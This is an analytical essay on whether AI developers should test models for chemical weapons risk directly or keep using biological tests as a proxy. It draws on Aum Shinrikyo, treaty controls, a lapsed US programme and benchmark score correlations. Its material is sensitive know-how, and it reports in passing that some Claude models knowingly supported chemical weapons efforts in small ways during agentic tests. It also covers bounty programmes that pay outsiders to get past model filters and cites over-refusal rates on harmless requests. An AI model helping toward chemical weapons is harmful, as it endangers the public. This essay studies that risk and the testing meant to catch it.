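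There is a stronger version of the argument, which accepts that models make information more useful but holds that materials are the real obstacle. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), the paper that introduced the test of dangerous knowledge described earlier, answers this objection for biology. It gives three reasons to test knowledge anyway:

- Obstacles to getting equipment and supplies may shrink as laboratories become more automated and more companies do experiments for hire.
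- Some knowledge helps a person get past those obstacles.
- Knowing about more dangerous threats raises the expected damage even if the obstacles stay the same, because the few people who get past them will do more harm.

The first two reasons apply equally to chemical weapons. The third is weaker for them, because the amount of material limits the harm no matter how much the attacker knows.

### What Aum Shinrikyo had besides information

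People who think published information isn't enough to make a chemical weapon usually cite tacit knowledge. The OPCW's scientific advisers write that making highly toxic chemicals illegally has historically required a lot of this knowledge, gained by fixing problems and increasing production. They also name access to ingredients, specialized equipment and supply chains as barriers.

Aum Shinrikyo, whose two nerve agent attacks on the public killed 21 or 22 people, shows how much a group can need besides information. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that it had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, around two dozen properties there, and offices in three other countries. The group was willing to spend millions of dollars on chemical and biological weapons and built its own production facilities. About a dozen people in the leader's inner circle carried out the attacks and other serious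 crimes, while ordinary members helped staff the facilities, probably often without knowing their purpose.

Very few people who might misuse a chatbot have resources like Aum's. Even with those resources, Aum caused mass casualties with only one of the chemical agents it produced. It made small amounts of several others and tried to assassinate people with some of them. Most of those attempts failed, though one killed a man in Osaka in December 1994. If published knowledge had been enough, a group with this much money should have done better.

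But Aum's chemists seem to have struggled less with tacit knowledge than its biologists did. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study based on interviews with former members, said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". With chemical weapons, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe", as quoted in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Aum could also buy the equipment and materials it needed on the open market. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the same study, agrees that tacit knowledge mattered more for the biological programme, whose head had trained in virology and had no practical experience with bacteria.

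Aum's experience suggests that trained chemists with money and a place to work can get a long way with published knowledge, so it doesn't support a simple claim that tacit knowledge protects people from chemical weapons. A model would add relatively little for such chemists. But Danzig specifies that they be "appropriately trained", and most people aren't. A developer would want to know how much of that training a model can replace, and testing whether the model knows the recipe wouldn't measure that.

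Aum is also a poor guide to how well today's controls work, because it made most of its purchases before they existed. The CWC didn't come into force until 1997, and Japan passed its law against making chemical weapons only after the Tokyo attack. A group that tried to buy the same things now would face more questions.

Fear of getting caught held Aum back. In 1990 police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police didn't know that Aum was building chemical weapons facilities on the land, but Aum expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. CNAS reports that police action led the group to shelve its weapons programmes several times, although it calls the pursuit of the cult "remarkably lax". Aum also avoided buying bacteria from legitimate collections, apparently because it worried that investigators could trace the purchase. A control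 can therefore work without anyone refusing a sale, as long as the buyer thinks someone is keeping records.

Bad management also contributed to Aum's failures. Senior members exaggerated their progress to please the leader, and the group went ahead with biological attacks without good evidence that it had produced anything harmful. Bleek thinks that Aum's failures in biology had as much to do with bungling as with the difficulty of the task, and that later groups may be less inept. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) describes the difficulties in more detail. An AI model might have helped Aum most by giving honest technical feedback that corrected the group's wishful thinking. This benefit is hard to measure with any test that gives a volunteer a clear task and a fixed amount of time.

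### A challenge to tacit knowledge

Brent and McKelvey argue in the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb, and earlier efforts to write down the steps for producing viruses. From these cases they list things that make a technical project succeed, and argue that a language model can put them into words. If so, much of what people call tacit knowledge is knowledge that no one had yet explained.

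To test this, Brent and McKelvey questioned three models from 2024 about a difficult task in virology. They found the models' guidance accurate and concluded that such models could already help a motivated person develop biological weapons. Developers have released far more capable models since then.

The bomber in the chemical case wasn't a large organization with its own laboratories, and so is a closer match than Aum to the beginner whom developers worry about. But the case is weak evidence about chemical weapons. Explosives and poisons do damage in different ways, and someone who can make one may not be able to make or use the other. The case is also a single success, and people who tried something similar and failed are much less likely to become case studies. It therefore shows that a determined person can manage such work, but not how often one succeeds.

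The bomber succeeded in 2011, more than ten years before ChatGPT was released. If he could learn what he needed from written sources, then tacit knowledge was a weaker barrier than many assumed, but a model also had less to add. The case is a reason to worry about AI only if models would let many more people do what only an unusually persistent person could do before. That's plausible, but neither this case nor conversations in which two researchers judge a model's answers can show it.

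Brent and McKelvey want better benchmarks based on the elements of success they identify, though they warn that benchmarks alone may not be enough. Their conclusions are about biology, and they use chemistry only as an example. A trial could test whether a model helps beginners by having them try a harmless piece of practical work with and without one, but no one seems to have run such a trial in chemistry.

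### Where the controls are weak

The ban covers every toxic chemical, but the checks concentrate on those listed in the treaty's schedules. OPCW inspectors focus mainly on scheduled chemicals, which are also the basis of the proficiency tests for the OPCW's partner laboratories and the core of national export lists, according to *Looking ahead adapting verification* (2024), a blog post on the future of the treaty. The post's main criticism is that governments drew up the schedules with twentieth-century weapons in mind. Many toxic chemicals that industry uses every day aren't on them. Some factories that make unlisted chemicals must also declare themselves, but under looser rules.

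Modern industry depends on so many poisonous substances that inspectors couldn't track them all, and strict controls on each one would disrupt a great deal of ordinary business. The lists therefore mainly protect people against recognized weapons, which are generally the deadliest. Ordinary toxic chemicals are easier to get, but an attacker would usually need more of them to do the same harm.

START's database contains far more chemical attacks than biological ones, even though governments control chemical materials more thoroughly. This may be partly because controls on the worst agents don't stop people from using chemicals that are easier to get. Most of the chemical attacks killed nobody, which is roughly what one would expect if the controls were keeping attackers from the most dangerous materials, but also if most attackers were incompetent.

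The lists also take time to change. After the attack on Sergei Skripal in England in March 2018, it took almost 17 months to add the family of nerve agents involved to the schedules, by Modern Diplomacy's count. But members did not vote for the change until November 2019, nearly 21 months after the attack, and it took effect in June 2020. The ban by purpose made it illegal to use the agent as a weapon all along, but in the meantime no one had to declare it as a scheduled chemical.

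National laws also vary. By July 2025, 166 of the 193 members had reported passing laws to carry out the treaty, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). Only 130 of them had laws covering everything the OPCW considers the minimum, including penalties, controls on toxic chemicals and rules for citizens abroad. The other 27 members had reported no such law, and only nine of those answered the OPCW's latest request for information.

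Three years earlier, the OPCW had counted 158 members with laws and 122 with complete ones, so both numbers had risen slowly, by eight. These figures come from governments' own reports and describe what the law says, not how well anyone enforces it. A country with a complete law may have no one to inspect a warehouse. Countries without a special law presumably still punish people for poisoning others, but they may have no way to intervene earlier, when someone is only gathering materials.

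### A US programme that lapsed

Controls can also lapse. From 2007, the United States' Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) required companies to protect dangerous chemicals against theft and attack. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to renew the programme, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, and the programme expired, as described in Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023).

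It had covered about 3,200 high-risk facilities, 7% of the roughly 45,000 in the country that handled hazardous chemicals. The covered facilities had to meet 18 security standards, and officials were supposed to inspect them every two years. Inspectors found problems such as unmonitored alarm systems, incorrectly labelled chemicals and missing background checks. These details come from *Chemical Security* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress.

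Officials and companies told GAO that the worst loss was the vetting of staff. When the programme ended, it was continuously checking about 500,000 people against the government's terrorist watchlist, and over the years it had found some who were listed. The vetting cost about $500,000 a year. Companies can't do these checks themselves, because only the government has access to the list.

Three years later the programme was still lapsed, according to CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection*. The responsible agency still offers free voluntary help, but its chemical-sector staff fell from 214 in 2024 to 52 in 2025, and it cut back most of its visits to facilities. In September 2026 GAO recommended a voluntary version of the vetting, and the Department of Homeland Security disagreed.

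No one has measured how much the lapse increased the risk. Many companies presumably kept their fences and cameras, and other rules on hazardous chemicals still apply. The lapse's effect on the danger from AI is also unclear. Someone who stole a finished toxic chemical wouldn't need a model to explain how to make one, so chemical knowledge would matter less than before for that kind of attack. But someone who stole ingredients would still need to know what to do with them, so a model's help would become more useful.

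### When a laboratory does the work for its customer

Most controls are based on the assumption that anyone who wants a dangerous chemical has to buy and handle physical items. Remote laboratories weaken that assumption. In a "cloud lab", a customer sends instructions over the internet, and machines at the company's site run the experiment and return the results. A 2025 study that the OPCW's advisers cite identified 15 organizations that run such laboratories. "Self-driving" laboratories go further by using software to choose the next experiment based on each result.

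The advisers consider what could happen if these services are combined with AI tools that plan how to make a chemical. In principle, a customer could have a complex molecule designed and made without handling any ingredients or equipment. Monitoring purchases might then give "only a partial picture", in their words, because the laboratory would buy the supplies, and its purchases would look normal.

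The same arrangement could weaken the skill barrier, since the machines and the company's staff would provide much of the practical ability the customer lacked. The arguments from materials and from tacit knowledge would then both fail. Someone who thinks either barrier is enough by itself should find this arrangement more worrying than a model that only gets better at answering questions.

The advisers report no case of anyone misusing a remote laboratory to make a chemical weapon, so this risk is still a forecast. Many planning tools are specialized software rather than general chatbots, so testing only a chatbot would miss part of the risk. The advisers note that AI agents can now coordinate several stages of design and testing by themselves, so the division between specialized tools and chatbots may not last.

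Remote laboratories also create a new opportunity to screen for misuse. A shop that sells glassware doesn't know what its customers do with it, but a cloud lab receives the full instructions for every experiment and can record them. It can also verify who its customers are and refuse suspicious requests, though how much protection this gives will depend on the least careful company. According to one review that the advisers cite, the safety and security concerns are manageable if people remain accountable and the systems are secure against hackers. The advisers recommend that the OPCW follow the technology closely and encourage companies to screen customers, and they also suggest testing the planning tools themselves.

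### How controls change the value of information

As a hypothetical example of how controls and information interact, suppose an attacker needs both materials and skill, and a model raises the chance of having enough skill from 10% to 20%.

| | Strong controls | Weak controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting the materials | 1% | 50% |
| Successes per 1,000 attempts without the model | 1 | 50 |
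| Successes per 1,000 attempts with the model | 2 | 100 |
| Extra successes | 1 | 50 |

The model doubles the number of successes in both columns, but it does 50 times as much additional harm where controls are weak. Strong controls make information much less useful to an attacker, so a developer whose users all lived under strong controls could reasonably give chemical weapons risk a low priority.

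But developers release their models in many countries at once. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 would-be attackers face the strong controls and 100 face the weak ones. The model then leads to about six extra successes, five of them among the 100. A developer that judged the risk by the controls most people face would miss most of the risk. It would also underestimate the risk if the model helped people get materials as well as skill, because their chances of getting each would rise together.

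The same arithmetic favours testing biology first if controls on its materials are weaker, which they probably are once someone has a first sample. It doesn't measure how large the difference is, and it can't replace a chemical test, because it depends on the gain in skill, which such a test would have to measure.

A developer that relied on material controls would also have to keep track of changes to them. The US programme lapsed in July 2023, about two months before AI companies began to publish their policies on severe risks. A company relying on it would have had to notice the lapse and reassess how much its models could help someone with chemistry.

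## Whether a biological test can stand in for a chemical one

OpenAI rates models for both biological and chemical risk by testing them on biology, which works only if ability in the two fields rises and falls together. This assumes that both depend on one general scientific ability. A model that remembers a lot and can follow a technical argument should do well in either subject, so a model too weak to help with a virus should also be too weak to help with a poison. Brent and McKelvey rely on a similar assumption when they use a bomb-maker's chemistry to argue about biological weapons.

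It's a sensible assumption, and anyone can test it by comparing the scores of models that have taken both kinds of test.

### Scores for the same models in both fields

The largest set of paired scores comes from *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, in which researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested 18 models on the biology and chemistry sections of WMDP. They tested three of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which makes 21 pairs of scores. The correlations below are calculated from those published scores.

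Across the 21 pairs, the correlation between biology and chemistry scores is 0.86. That is high, since 0 would mean a model's biology score was no help in predicting its chemistry score, and 1 would mean the prediction was exact. Someone who predicted each chemistry score from the biology score would typically be off by 3 or 4 points.

The correlation is much weaker among the stronger models, falling to 0.57 for the 11 pairs with a biology score of at least 83%. Some of that fall is a statistical effect, because correlations tend to shrink when the scores are close together. But developers mostly need to make decisions about strong models, and for those the biology score is a less reliable guide to chemistry performance.

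The table gives some of the pairs, along with scores on BioLP-Bench, a test in which models must find the mistake that would make a laboratory procedure fail. The figures for Grok 4 Fast come from xAI, and the rest come from the Shanghai researchers.

| | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | BioLP-Bench (biology) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 60.5% | 43.3% | 38.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 73.5% | 53.7% | 8.9% |
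| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83.0% | 64.7% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84.4% | 77.2% | 11.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85.1% | 69.4% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.2% | 79.4% | 37.0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 85.2% | 77.5% | 39.0% |
| o4-mini | 87.7% | 71.8% | 45.1% |

Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast have almost identical biology scores, but their chemistry scores differ by up to 10 points. Among the Shanghai pairs, o4-mini ranked first in biology and sixth in chemistry, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did the reverse.

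Some of these gaps may not reflect differences in ability. xAI removed Grok's safeguards before testing it, but the Shanghai researchers made little effort to draw out each model's best performance. Refusals could therefore have lowered some models' scores in the Shanghai tests, perhaps more in one subject than the other.

The Shanghai data also include MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge across many subjects. Its correlation with the chemistry score is 0.85, almost the same as the biology quiz's. This fits the idea that a general ability drives both the biology and chemistry scores. It also slightly weakens the case for using biology as the proxy, because on this evidence a biology quiz is no better a guide to chemistry than a general quiz.

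Developers' own reports add few pairs of biological and chemical scores, since xAI is unusual in publishing both. The reports are also hard to combine. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that each included useful details the others left out.

The best independent support for using a biological test as a proxy is that models appear to have reached expert level in biology before chemistry. The UK AI Security Institute has private question sets in both subjects, covering general knowledge, experiment design and laboratory techniques. Its *Read the Frontier AI Trends Report* states that a model first beat biology PhD holders on the biology set in 2024, and that models have since moved far beyond that level, with chemistry "fast catching up". If this order usually holds, a biological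 test will tend to warn of chemical risk early, which is safer than warning late. But the order could also depend on how hard each question set is and which experts answered it. Experts averaged 48% on the chemistry set and 38% on the biology set, so models needed a higher score to beat them in chemistry.

### Why matching quiz scores don't show matching practical help

The two WMDP sections come from the same project and both use multiple-choice questions, so some of the agreement between them may come from skill at that format. A person trying to make a weapon wouldn't have a list of possible answers to choose from. The Shanghai data include other kinds of biological tests, so they can be used to check whether the format explains some of the agreement.

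| Biological test | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology (multiple choice) | WMDP chemistry (multiple choice) | 0.86 |
| ProtocolQA, on fixing laboratory procedures (multiple choice) | WMDP chemistry (multiple choice) | 0.77 |
| BioLP-Bench, on finding errors in procedures (written answers) | WMDP chemistry (multiple choice) | 0.54 |
| WMDP biology (multiple choice) | BioLP-Bench (written answers) | 0.59 |
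| Predicting whether proteins are toxic | Predicting whether other molecules are toxic | 0.48 |

A model's score on the biology quiz predicts its score on the chemistry quiz better than it predicts its score on BioLP-Bench, a practical biology test. In these data, the kind of test seems to matter at least as much as the subject. The clearest example is the contrast between DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4. DeepSeek-V3 found the error in only 11.4% of the BioLP-Bench procedures, against 44.6% for Sonnet 4, but scored more than 12 points higher on the chemistry quiz.

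The biological and chemical toxicity tests involve much the same kind of judgement, but models' scores on the two are barely correlated. The best model at judging the toxicity of proteins, o4-mini with 91%, came 16th out of 21 at judging that of other molecules.

I wouldn't rely on the exact numbers, because many of the 21 pairs come from the same few families of models and so aren't independent. The difference between 0.48 and 0.59 could easily be chance. The drop from 0.86 to about 0.5 is harder to dismiss as chance.

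Developers would most like to know whether models that give more practical help in biology also give more in chemistry. The Shanghai researchers can't tell from their data, because they used two tests of biological troubleshooting and none of chemical troubleshooting. Their chemistry quiz, the chemistry section of WMDP, also covers explosives, so it doesn't measure knowledge of chemical weapons alone.

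Quiz scores may also be a poor guide to uplift in either field. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* cites earlier studies in which GPT-4 answered 60–75% of WMDP's questions correctly, while a range of models gave people no significant advantage over the internet alone. Those studies used older models, and later trials in biology found more uplift. Still, SecureBio describes the link between benchmark scores and real-world risk as an open question. Using biology as a proxy for chemistry adds a second uncertain step, from one field to the other.

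### The four possible combinations

A model can be strong or weak in each field, which gives four combinations. The proxy gives the right answer when the model is strong in both fields or weak in both. The table also shows how many of the 21 Shanghai pairs would fall into each combination if "high" meant at least 85% in biology and at least 75% in chemistry. These cut-offs are invented, and no developer uses them.

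| | Chemistry low | Chemistry high |
|---|---|---|
| **Biology low** | The proxy correctly raises no alarm (13 pairs) | The proxy misses a chemical danger (1 pair) |
| **Biology high** | The proxy leads to chemical safeguards that the model doesn't need (4 pairs) | The proxy correctly raises the alarm (3 pairs) |

The biology test missed one dangerous model, DeepSeek-V3, which scored only 0.6 points below the cut-off. No model in the data did very badly in biology and very well in chemistry.

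The proxy's failure rate depends heavily on the cut-offs. If "high" means better than the human experts on WMDP, all 21 pairs count as high in both subjects, and the proxy never fails. The expert marks come from only two people in each field. If a developer instead judged biology by the expert mark on BioLP-Bench and chemistry by the expert mark on WMDP, 19 of the 21 would count as missed dangers, mostly because BioLP-Bench is a harder test than WMDP. Nobody can say how often the proxy fails without first deciding what level of chemical ability is dangerous, and developers haven't published a score for that.

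Outside these data, there doesn't seem to be a published case of a model that was judged safe in biology but proved dangerous in chemistry. This is only mildly reassuring, since a developer that runs no chemical tests can't discover such a case. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists no chemical evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Anthropic or anyone else.

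However, developers could plausibly create such a model by accident. SecureBio gave AI companies lists of dangerous biological topics so that they could filter those topics out of their training data. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that the company removed some training data to reduce dangerous abilities, and that this lowered its models' performance somewhat. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* attributes that model's relative weakness on biological threats partly to Anthropic avoiding relevant training.

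This improves safety but makes the biological test a worse proxy for chemical risk. A biological test can serve as a guide to chemistry because general ability drives both scores. Once a developer deliberately lowers the biology score by filtering, a low score may mean only that the filtering worked. The two scores might still match if the developer filtered chemistry just as thoroughly, but filtering based on a list of biological topics wouldn't do that.

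The opposite error is to overestimate the chemical risk of a model that is strong in biology but weak in chemistry. This error probably happens more often but does less harm, mostly to chemists whose ordinary questions are refused. Under the invented cut-offs, it accounts for four pairs, including o4-mini's.

Those refusals are rare. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary that quotes Anthropic's card, reports that Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, up from 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. Chemical weapons was one of the main areas affected, along with cybersecurity and human trafficking. These figures don't measure whether the model could have given dangerous help with chemistry, so we can't tell from them whether the caution was needed.

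### Whether a chemical result would change any decision

A developer that accepts all of this and still declines to run a chemical test can best defend its decision by arguing that the result wouldn't change the model's rating or safeguards. OpenAI could make this argument for Astra, and Anthropic could make it for Opus 5, which it treats as having CB-1 abilities. Anthropic later gave Sonnet 5.5 the same chemical and biological protections.

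This argument is hard to dispute for the rating itself, but it applies only to models that have already reached the threshold. Developers also release smaller and cheaper models. In February 2026 Anthropic still kept Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 under lighter protections. One reason was that people using Sonnet 4 averaged only 42% in the trial on planning a biological weapon, well below those using Opus 4. Anthropic lists this trial in a table of evidence about "chemical and biological weapons capabilities", but every test in the table is biological.

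A worrying chemical result could have changed the decision for a model like Sonnet 4. The Shanghai scores suggest that Anthropic decided correctly, since Sonnet 4 came 13th out of 21 on the chemistry quiz, behind the older Sonnet 3.7, but it would have been better to know that before deciding. The decision can also be close for cheaper models. Anthropic judged the uplift from Sonnet 5 to be limited, with some uncertainty, before putting Sonnet 5.5 in the CB-1 group.

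Some developers release "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. These developers can't filter users' conversations or fix a weakness later, so the argument that safeguards already cover chemistry doesn't apply to their models. Thirteen of the 18 models in the Shanghai study are open-weight, including DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which had the second- and third-highest chemistry scores.

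The main safeguard left is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, and a chemical test could show whether the developer needs to do this for chemistry. This protection is limited, because Anthropic thinks a sophisticated attacker with a copy of a model could plausibly undo the removal with further training. A developer willing to publish a model that beats experts on dangerous biology also probably won't hold it back over chemistry, so the test is more likely to affect a developer that has filtered out biology and believes the model is now safe.

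A claim that safeguards cover both biology and chemistry doesn't show that they work in both. Anthropic pays outsiders up to $45,000 for a general way around its filters, and an average of more than 100 people a month have taken part. They try to get answers to eight harmful questions, all about biology. Their failure to do so is decent evidence that the biological filters are strong, but weaker evidence that the chemical filters are.

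Anthropic also designs its defences around the time a biological weapon takes to make. It expects a beginner to need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months, so it worries most about tricks that keep working that long. It is less confident in its protection if a short exchange can give substantial help. A chemical trial could estimate whether a chemical project would need more or fewer questions, and the answer might change which weaknesses Anthropic fixes first.

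A model's refusal rate in biology is a poor guide to its rate in chemistry. On one set of harmful questions in the Shanghai study, all 21 model settings refused less often in chemistry than in biology. GPT-4o, for example, refused 93% of the biological questions and 10% of the chemical ones. On another set, SOSBench, 18 of the 21 refused more often in chemistry. The results may differ because the chemistry questions in the first set are milder.

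Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that two newer models, Opus 4.5 and 4.6, knowingly supported efforts towards chemical weapons "in small ways" in some tests where they operated a computer. The models were willing to help in those tests, but this doesn't show that their help would have been useful.

Much of this is an argument for testing the safeguards on chemistry, which a developer could do without measuring the model's chemical ability. A capability evaluation becomes useful when the developer has to decide how broad a filter should be. If a model gives no real help with some area of chemistry, blocking that area inconveniences chemists without reducing risk. Developers can exempt trusted users, and Anthropic allows up to 10,000 exemptions at one life sciences company, but it has to vet them manually. A more precise filter would help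 users who don't have an exemption.

The claim that a chemical test changes nothing is weakest for novel weapons, because Anthropic hasn't concluded that any of these models crosses CB-2, so the decision is still open each time it assesses a model. The decision is also getting harder. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* describes the judgement that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2 as "much less clear" than for earlier models.

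Anthropic listed seven kinds of evidence for its judgment that Opus 4.6 couldn't help well-resourced groups produce novel chemical or biological weapons, and all seven were biological. It has since added chemical experts for some models. Inventing a new chemical weapon depends on predicting what an unfamiliar molecule will do, and skill with proteins may not carry over to that task. The correlation of 0.48 between the two toxicity tests doesn't directly measure whether it does, but it is some evidence against using biological tests in place of chemical ones.

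If one judgement covers both fields, a mistake about one can also affect the other. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* estimates that, in the test on RNA sequences, the human participants had 2 to 10 times the resources that Anthropic gave the model. If so, Mythos 5.1 may be better at biology than its score suggests. Anthropic at least had the chemists' separate opinions to check its judgement against. If a developer had only biological tests, the same mistake would lead it to underestimate both risks, and it would have no chemical evidence to check against.

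### How much a separate test is worth

A missed chemical danger would probably do less harm than a missed biological one. Anthropic adds that a catastrophe from chemical weapons would likely take many smaller attacks, which would give people a chance to notice and respond. This is a fair reason to test less for chemical risk but a much weaker reason not to test at all, particularly as the first step, running WMDP's chemistry section, takes so little work.

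The quiz can't establish that a model is dangerous, but it can show when biology has become a less reliable proxy for chemistry. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 8 points higher in chemistry than its biology score would predict. A developer that saw such a gap could pay chemists to question the model, and one that didn't could put most of its effort into biology. Outsiders can also keep the two scores separate. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that Concordia AI's public monitoring platform already tracks biological and chemical risks as separate domains for models from 15 developers.

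## Who is able to do the testing

Anyone can run WMDP's chemistry section, but a developer that wants chemists to question its model must find some who know about chemical weapons and are free to talk about them. In biology, several organisations supply such experts and write tests for AI developers. Most chemical weapons experts work for governments, and few of them work on AI. Developers might therefore test biology more because more people are available to do it, and not because they have compared the risks. This explanation fits developers that rely on public benchmarks better than it fits OpenAI and Anthropic, which can afford to hire almost anyone.

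### Who builds the biological tests

SecureBio writes tests that several developers use, and it examines new models for them. RAND, a US research institute, has run exercises in which teams plan a biological attack with and without a language model. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, runs the AIxBio Global Forum, where scientists, companies and officials discuss AI and biology. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry group, has published work on how to evaluate models for biological risk.

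| Job | Biology | Closest match in chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tests that several developers can use | SecureBio | WMDP's chemistry section |
| Studying how attackers might use a model | RAND | START, though it studies past attacks rather than AI models |
| Agreeing on methods across the industry | The Frontier Model Forum's biosafety work | The same group, which has raised concerns about chemical weapons |
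| Bringing scientists, companies and officials together | NTI's AIxBio Global Forum | The OPCW's meetings on AI |

The first row matters most for testing. SecureBio keeps writing new tests and has specialists on hand when a developer finishes a model, and no chemical organisation seems to do the same. The UK AI Security Institute comes closest, since it has private question sets in both fields. One team can therefore cover both subjects if it has the staff, but as a government body the institute can't simply hand its questions to every developer.

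The OPCW has many chemists, but it has focused on using AI in its own work. In June 2025, the OPCW and China held a four-day workshop in Shanghai for 39 participants from 28 countries, the OPCW's first AI training programme for member governments. OPCW's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025) also describes a research competition that selected four projects, all aimed at improving the OPCW's chemical identification and forensic work.

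The OPCW's working group on AI later made 16 recommendations, which Hotchkiss and Mousannif summarise in *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*. None of them, as summarised, is a programme for testing general-purpose models. The closest is a proposal that the OPCW itself use AI tools to look for new chemical threats. This would teach its staff a lot about those tools, but not how much a chatbot helps a beginner. While AI companies are looking for chemical weapons experts, the group also recommended that the OPCW recruit AI specialists and depend less on outsiders.

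### What pandemic money paid for

Biosecurity had wealthy supporters before COVID-19. Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, made the field a priority around 2015. In 2017 it gave $16 million to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Pannu and colleagues, most of whom work at the center, published advice in 2024 on which biological abilities AI developers should test for. Open Philanthropy also paid for a lot of early AI safety research, which probably made it easier for biosecurity specialists and AI researchers to find each other.

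The pandemic then brought in government money. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending about $65 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for future pandemics, though Congress provided only a small part of it. Governments and foundations also set up a Pandemic Fund at the World Bank with about $2 billion in initial funding. By comparison, the OPCW runs its whole inspection system on less than €100 million a year.

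Pandemic money mostly pays for things like vaccines, laboratories and disease monitoring, and none of these sums is a budget for AI testing. But pandemic money also pays the salaries of outbreak specialists, some of whom can move into AI evaluation. Developers and funders don't seem to publish separate spending figures for biological and chemical evaluations, so the difference in direct funding is unknown.

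Governments are still expanding their biological defenses. The Science and Technology Directorate of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) plans "large investments" in biosurveillance, or monitoring for signs of an outbreak or attack. The directorate wants more testing sites, partnerships with industry and new internal roles to lead the work (Wilkinson, 2026, *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities*).

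### Where chemical weapons experts work

Much of the expertise is in defence laboratories, such as Porton Down in Britain and the US Army's chemical and biological centre at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. DHS has its own Chemical Security Analysis Center (CSAC), which opened an experimental laboratory at Aberdeen with the Army in 2022 (Arndt, 2022, *DHS, Army Partner to Provide New Chemical Security Laboratory Capability*). Other experts work at the OPCW or at the independent laboratories it designates to analyse its samples.

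A third group worked on destroying old stockpiles. In July 2023, the United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons, the last declared stockpile in the world. This was a success for the treaty, but it also ended the programmes that had given many people practical experience with these weapons.

These experts know different things. Someone at a designated laboratory may be very good at finding traces of a nerve agent in soil but not know much about where a beginner would get stuck trying to make one. Someone from a destruction plant knows how to handle and neutralise a weapon that already exists. Only some of these experts can do what a developer needs, which is to read a model's advice and judge whether it would help an attacker overcome a real obstacle. But for a test of whether a model can help investigators find a secret programme, a former inspector might be more useful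 than someone who knows how to make the weapon.

The pool of experts is probably also ageing, at least among those with direct experience of producing chemical weapons. The United States stopped making them in 1990, so a chemist who was 30 then would be 66 in 2026. Younger experts have mostly learned through defensive work, which still includes studying how the weapons behave. There doesn't seem to be a public count of either group, so it's hard to say how severe the shortage is.

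Secrecy also limits hiring. An expert with a security clearance may recognise that a model's answer is dangerous but not be allowed to explain why to a company's uncleared staff. Writing a test can be difficult too, because a question based on secret knowledge could reveal the secret. Secrecy rules often still bind former government employees.

Biology has secret research as well, but university laboratories study many dangerous pathogens openly. Virologists can therefore write questions about problems from their own work, as scientists did for OpenAI's set of 156 questions about unpublished procedures. Few academic chemists have comparable experience with chemical weapons, because the CWC allows work with Schedule 1 chemicals only in small amounts and for a few purposes. Academic chemists could still write good questions about why ordinary reactions fail, a topic that covers much of what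 a developer would want to test.

Secrecy makes chemical testing slower and more dependent on governments, but not impossible. Information about nuclear weapons is at least as secret, and Anthropic still managed to use government expertise to test for nuclear risk. Staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration questioned Claude models in a secure environment for a year. According to Anthropic, the agency then gave the company a list of indicators that help distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy or medicine. This let the experts use their knowledge without sharing all of it with the company. CSAC or the Army's centre could in principle do the same for chemistry.

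### Cuts in Washington

A partnership of that kind would need a government agency with staff to spare. The U.S. Code section *Chemical Security Analysis Center* requires DHS to designate CSAC as one of its laboratories. This gives the centre some protection, but doesn't guarantee it a particular budget or staffing level. It's unclear how CSAC has fared since 2025. Its parent directorate's planned spending on biosurveillance is the clearest sign of the directorate's priorities, but it doesn't show whether the money will come from chemical work.

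Other chemical security work has shrunk. After the facility programme lapsed, the agency that ran it lost most of its chemical-sector staff. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the Trump administration has proposed eliminating the inspection programme and its 223 positions.

The government also stopped funding a group of university centres that did research for DHS. One of them, at Arizona State University, had helped the department identify early signs that a country might be pursuing chemical warfare, according to NOTUS's *DOGE Cuts Off Funds to Congressionally Mandated National Security Centers*. *Mind the Chemical Gap* recommends that developers test models on a similar task, so the people who did this work would have been good candidates to design the test.

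Not all the cuts favour biology, because closing the DHS office for countering weapons of mass destruction would weaken the government's work on biological threats as well as on others. Callahan, who led the office from 2023 to 2025, has argued against dismantling it, and her examples of what it prepares for are radiological and biological attacks.

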